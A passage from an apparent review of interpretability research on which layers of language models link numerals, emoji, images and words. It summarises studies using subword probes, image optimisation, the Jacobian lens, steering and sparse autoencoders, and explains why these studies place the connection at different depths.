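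Words split into more pieces took more layers. The vector at the last piece contained most of the necessary information by layer 2 for words in two pieces, and by layer 6 (19% of the way through the model) for words in six. In 12 models, this process occupied the first 6 to 30% of the layers. How a model represents word order seemed to matter more than its size. Models that give the attention mechanism the distance between tokens, as Llama does, took one to five layers, while those with a learned vector for each absolute position took five to ten.

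*Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in most of the six models tested, the geometry of combined word vectors resembles what adding the vectors of the pieces would produce. Addition can't be the whole process, because it ignores order and would give "or" plus "po" the same vector as "po" plus "or".

These experiments are a useful parallel for words and symbols because they show that a model can begin to connect two arbitrary token sequences in its first few layers. They don't show that the two vectors already match in those layers, because Busigin and Pinter measured the match at layer 30. The vector at layer 2 contained enough information to lead to that match, but the layers in between may have helped produce it.

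The parallel is weaker for emoji and for words such as "twenty-two". The tokenizer often splits these into several tokens itself, which leaves no single-token version to compare them with, so Busigin and Pinter had to exclude such words. If the timing is the same for emoji, Llama 2 7B would need about a fifth of its layers to assemble one made of six tokens.

### Pictures that match words at layer 1

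Images provide some evidence that a shared meaning can exist well before the middle layers. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image over 600 steps until the image's vector at that layer pointed in a similar direction. Finally, they asked GPT-5, which played no part in making the image, what it showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, Gemma's vectors for the word and for pictures of the planet probably had something meaningful in common.

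At layer 1 of 34, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and about 70% of the seasons. But the question named the category, and a random guess among the four seasons would be right 25% of the time. When the question didn't name the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities from any layer.

Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 (44% and 59%), where shared meaning should be strongest under the three-stage account, then partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. Similarly, in a separate comparison using photographs of apples and oranges, the vectors for the two words in Gemma's middle layers were closer to random noise than to the photographs.

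This may be specific to Gemma. InternVL 3 8B did not show the same problem in either test, although Wybitul and colleagues generated only animal images for it. The method also can't prove that a match is absent, because the search may fail to find a suitable image. The results are therefore a lower limit on how well words and images match at each layer.

Some of the generated images contained written text about the concept instead of a picture of it, even at layer 1. This suggests that the model also matches word tokens with the same words drawn in pixels, which is close to a connection between a concept word and a symbol. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many images contained such text.

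Krojer and colleagues provide further evidence that the match is present from the start. Their nearest-word method made 68% of image-patch vectors interpretable, averaged over 15 models and all the layers they studied. Comparing the patches with the model's embedding table made 32% interpretable, and the logit lens made 24% interpretable. The patch vectors also changed very little from layer to layer.

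In nine of these models, the researchers trained only the connector, the small network that passes image vectors to the language model. The connector apparently learned to produce vectors similar to those the language model already used for words in context. The match was therefore at least partly in place before layer 1. Gemma's images also go through a separate image network first. Because typed symbols skip this step, early matches between images and words are only weak evidence about which layers connect "7" or an emoji with its word.

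Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether the patches they could interpret affect the model's answers, so although they could read meaning at every depth, the model may not use it at every depth.

### A band of layers with nameable concepts

In Claude models, concepts that the model could put into words are easiest to find in a broad middle band of layers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this band with the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the band runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, where the lens is most informative. In later layers, the lens mainly shows the next token.

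Gurnee and colleagues compare the band to a global workspace, from the neuroscientific theory that many brain processes share access to a small amount of information. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place the finding in intermediate layers, but their commentary discusses the same experiments, so it does not independently confirm the depth.

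In one example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers, "seven" in still later ones, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last layers. The model had therefore turned an expression in digits into a state that the lens decodes as number words, even while its output was unrelated to numbers.

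Another example includes a causal test. The researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the lens along with the Chinese answer, 大. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 (long) instead. The test covered only one prompt, but it showed that directions associated with English words influenced which Chinese character the model wrote, something the logit lens alone could not have shown.

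A larger test gave weaker results for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another, such as France for China, and checked whether answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. They ran 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words. The answer changed as intended in 76 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

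They suggest two explanations. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the representations that the lens picks out, or its vectors for these numbers may not line up with the lens's directions for the number tokens. In either case, changing the direction for "seven" may fail even if the model represents seven well elsewhere.

#### Is the first third really empty?

The start of the band at 38% could be a weakness of the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore ran another test that did not rely on it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the country at the end with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

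e = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

The test mixed the embeddings of two countries, A and B, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. The proportion of country A is α, so at α = 0.3 the embedding is 30% of the way from country B to country A. In the early layers, the vector at the mixed embedding's position stayed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it was close to one country or the other, and switched abruptly between them as α passed a threshold.

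So something in the model does seem to change at around this depth. But the test measures how the model resolves an ambiguous input, and "7" is usually unambiguous. When the researchers used a single country's normal embedding, the country's name began to appear in the lens after only a few layers. The model might also connect a numeral with its word well before the band begins.

#### The depth depends on the task

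A number can appear at very different depths depending on how much calculation it requires. To evaluate (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 has to find 21, then 42, then 49. In the lens, the three numbers began to separate at about 71% of the model's depth. The leading candidate was first 21, then 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. All three are two-digit numerals, so their written form does not explain the difference.

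The task in the prompt can also determine whether the model uses a readable concept. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the answer changed to French. When they asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all these tasks.

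Sometimes the question even affects whether the lens can read a concept. When Claude continued text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no number for the width. Numbers appeared once the researchers asked how many characters a line contained. A study of "seven" and "7" could therefore get different results depending on whether the prompt uses the number in a calculation or only mentions it in passing.

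### The best layer for changing a concept

The layers where steering works best vary from one visual concept to another, which suggests that no single range of layers holds every concept. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) built a direction for each concept from 100 pairs of contrasting images, such as the same scene with and without a cat. They then added each direction to one layer at a time in six models.

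In the Gemma 3 models, steering towards emotions worked best in the middle layers, and steering towards abstract ideas such as justice worked best near the output. The best layers for visual styles were spread across the network. The best layers for objects fell into two groups, one in the middle and one near the output, but the objects in the two groups did not differ clearly in meaning.

The patterns were similar in the 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 but differed in other model families. Even if the exact depth of the connection were known in one model, it might be different in another, although this evidence concerns images.

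Deng and colleagues also measured how evenly the effect of steering was spread across layers. Their score is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. It is close to 0 if almost all the effect comes from one layer, and 1 if every layer has the same effect. They calculated it for several measures of success, and two of them gave very different pictures:

| Concept | Model mentions the concept | Score for the concept's token rises |
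|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Visual styles | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Emotions | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Abstract ideas | 0.43 | 0.94 |

By the first measure, objects seem to be represented in a few layers, but by the second, steering has a similar effect in almost every layer. Perhaps most layers can make the word "cat" more likely, but only a few can make the model write it. Deng and colleagues conclude that objects are localised. A third measure, how close the model's text is in meaning to the concept, supports this with a score of 0.02 for objects, but the scores for the other three kinds of concept are almost as low (0.04 to 0.05).

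They also connect this result with knowledge editing, in which researchers change some of a model's weights to alter a fact it has learned. In their view, editing methods can find specific knowledge because objects are localised. They steered vectors rather than editing weights, so their experiments do not test this directly.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layer causal tracing identified for a fact did not predict the layer where an edit to that fact worked best. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, so this result suggests caution in interpreting the layers that patching identifies.

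Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what another layer added, as long as the parts of the model that use the information come later. For example, researchers might edit layer 20 so that a model writes "8" when asked for the digit for seven. This would show that layer 20 can change the answer, but the model might normally connect "seven" with "7" at layer 6.

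### Why studies point to different layers

A feature can stay in the residual stream long after the layer that produced it. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features in neighbouring layers and found that many passed through from the previous layer. Researchers studying different layers can therefore find the same feature without learning which layer produced it.

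Lerner and colleagues also found features that were roughly logical combinations of earlier ones, and others that became more specialised in later layers. A general feature for seven might therefore be replaced by separate features for the word and the numeral. The overlap between the two forms would then fall, even though the model had connected them in earlier layers and already used that connection.

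Each method also works badly at some depths. The logit lens makes early layers look empty, and the Jacobian lens is noisy in roughly the first third of Claude. The generated images fail in the middle layers of Gemma, which may be due more to the method than to the model. Researchers who applied all three methods to the same connection could plausibly place it in late, middle and early layers respectively.

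Even within its best range, the Jacobian lens captures only part of what a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens and found that the lens's directions accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance. In their tests, this small part had most of the influence on what the model reported. The rest could still contain links between written forms that the model uses for other purposes or that don't affect its output.

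Many studies also examine too few layers to give a precise location. Wybitul and colleagues tested seven of Gemma's 34 layers, so the drop they found could begin anywhere from layer 11 to layer 15. Krojer and colleagues compared image patches with words from eight layers, including layers 4, 8 and 16 but no others in that range. A patch that best matched words from layer 8 might have matched words from layer 6 or 12 even better. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, which locates the start of the band to within a few percentage points of depth, but they note that this sampling makes the boundary look sharper than it is.

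Karne's follow-up study of Serbian is one of the few to test every layer, and it found high overlap across most of the network rather than a narrow peak. Testing every layer might also show that the single depths reported for drawn eyes and the heart are parts of much wider ranges. The 44% figure for number words comes from a study that did test every layer, but it marks only the highest-scoring layer, and neighbouring layers may have scored nearly as high.
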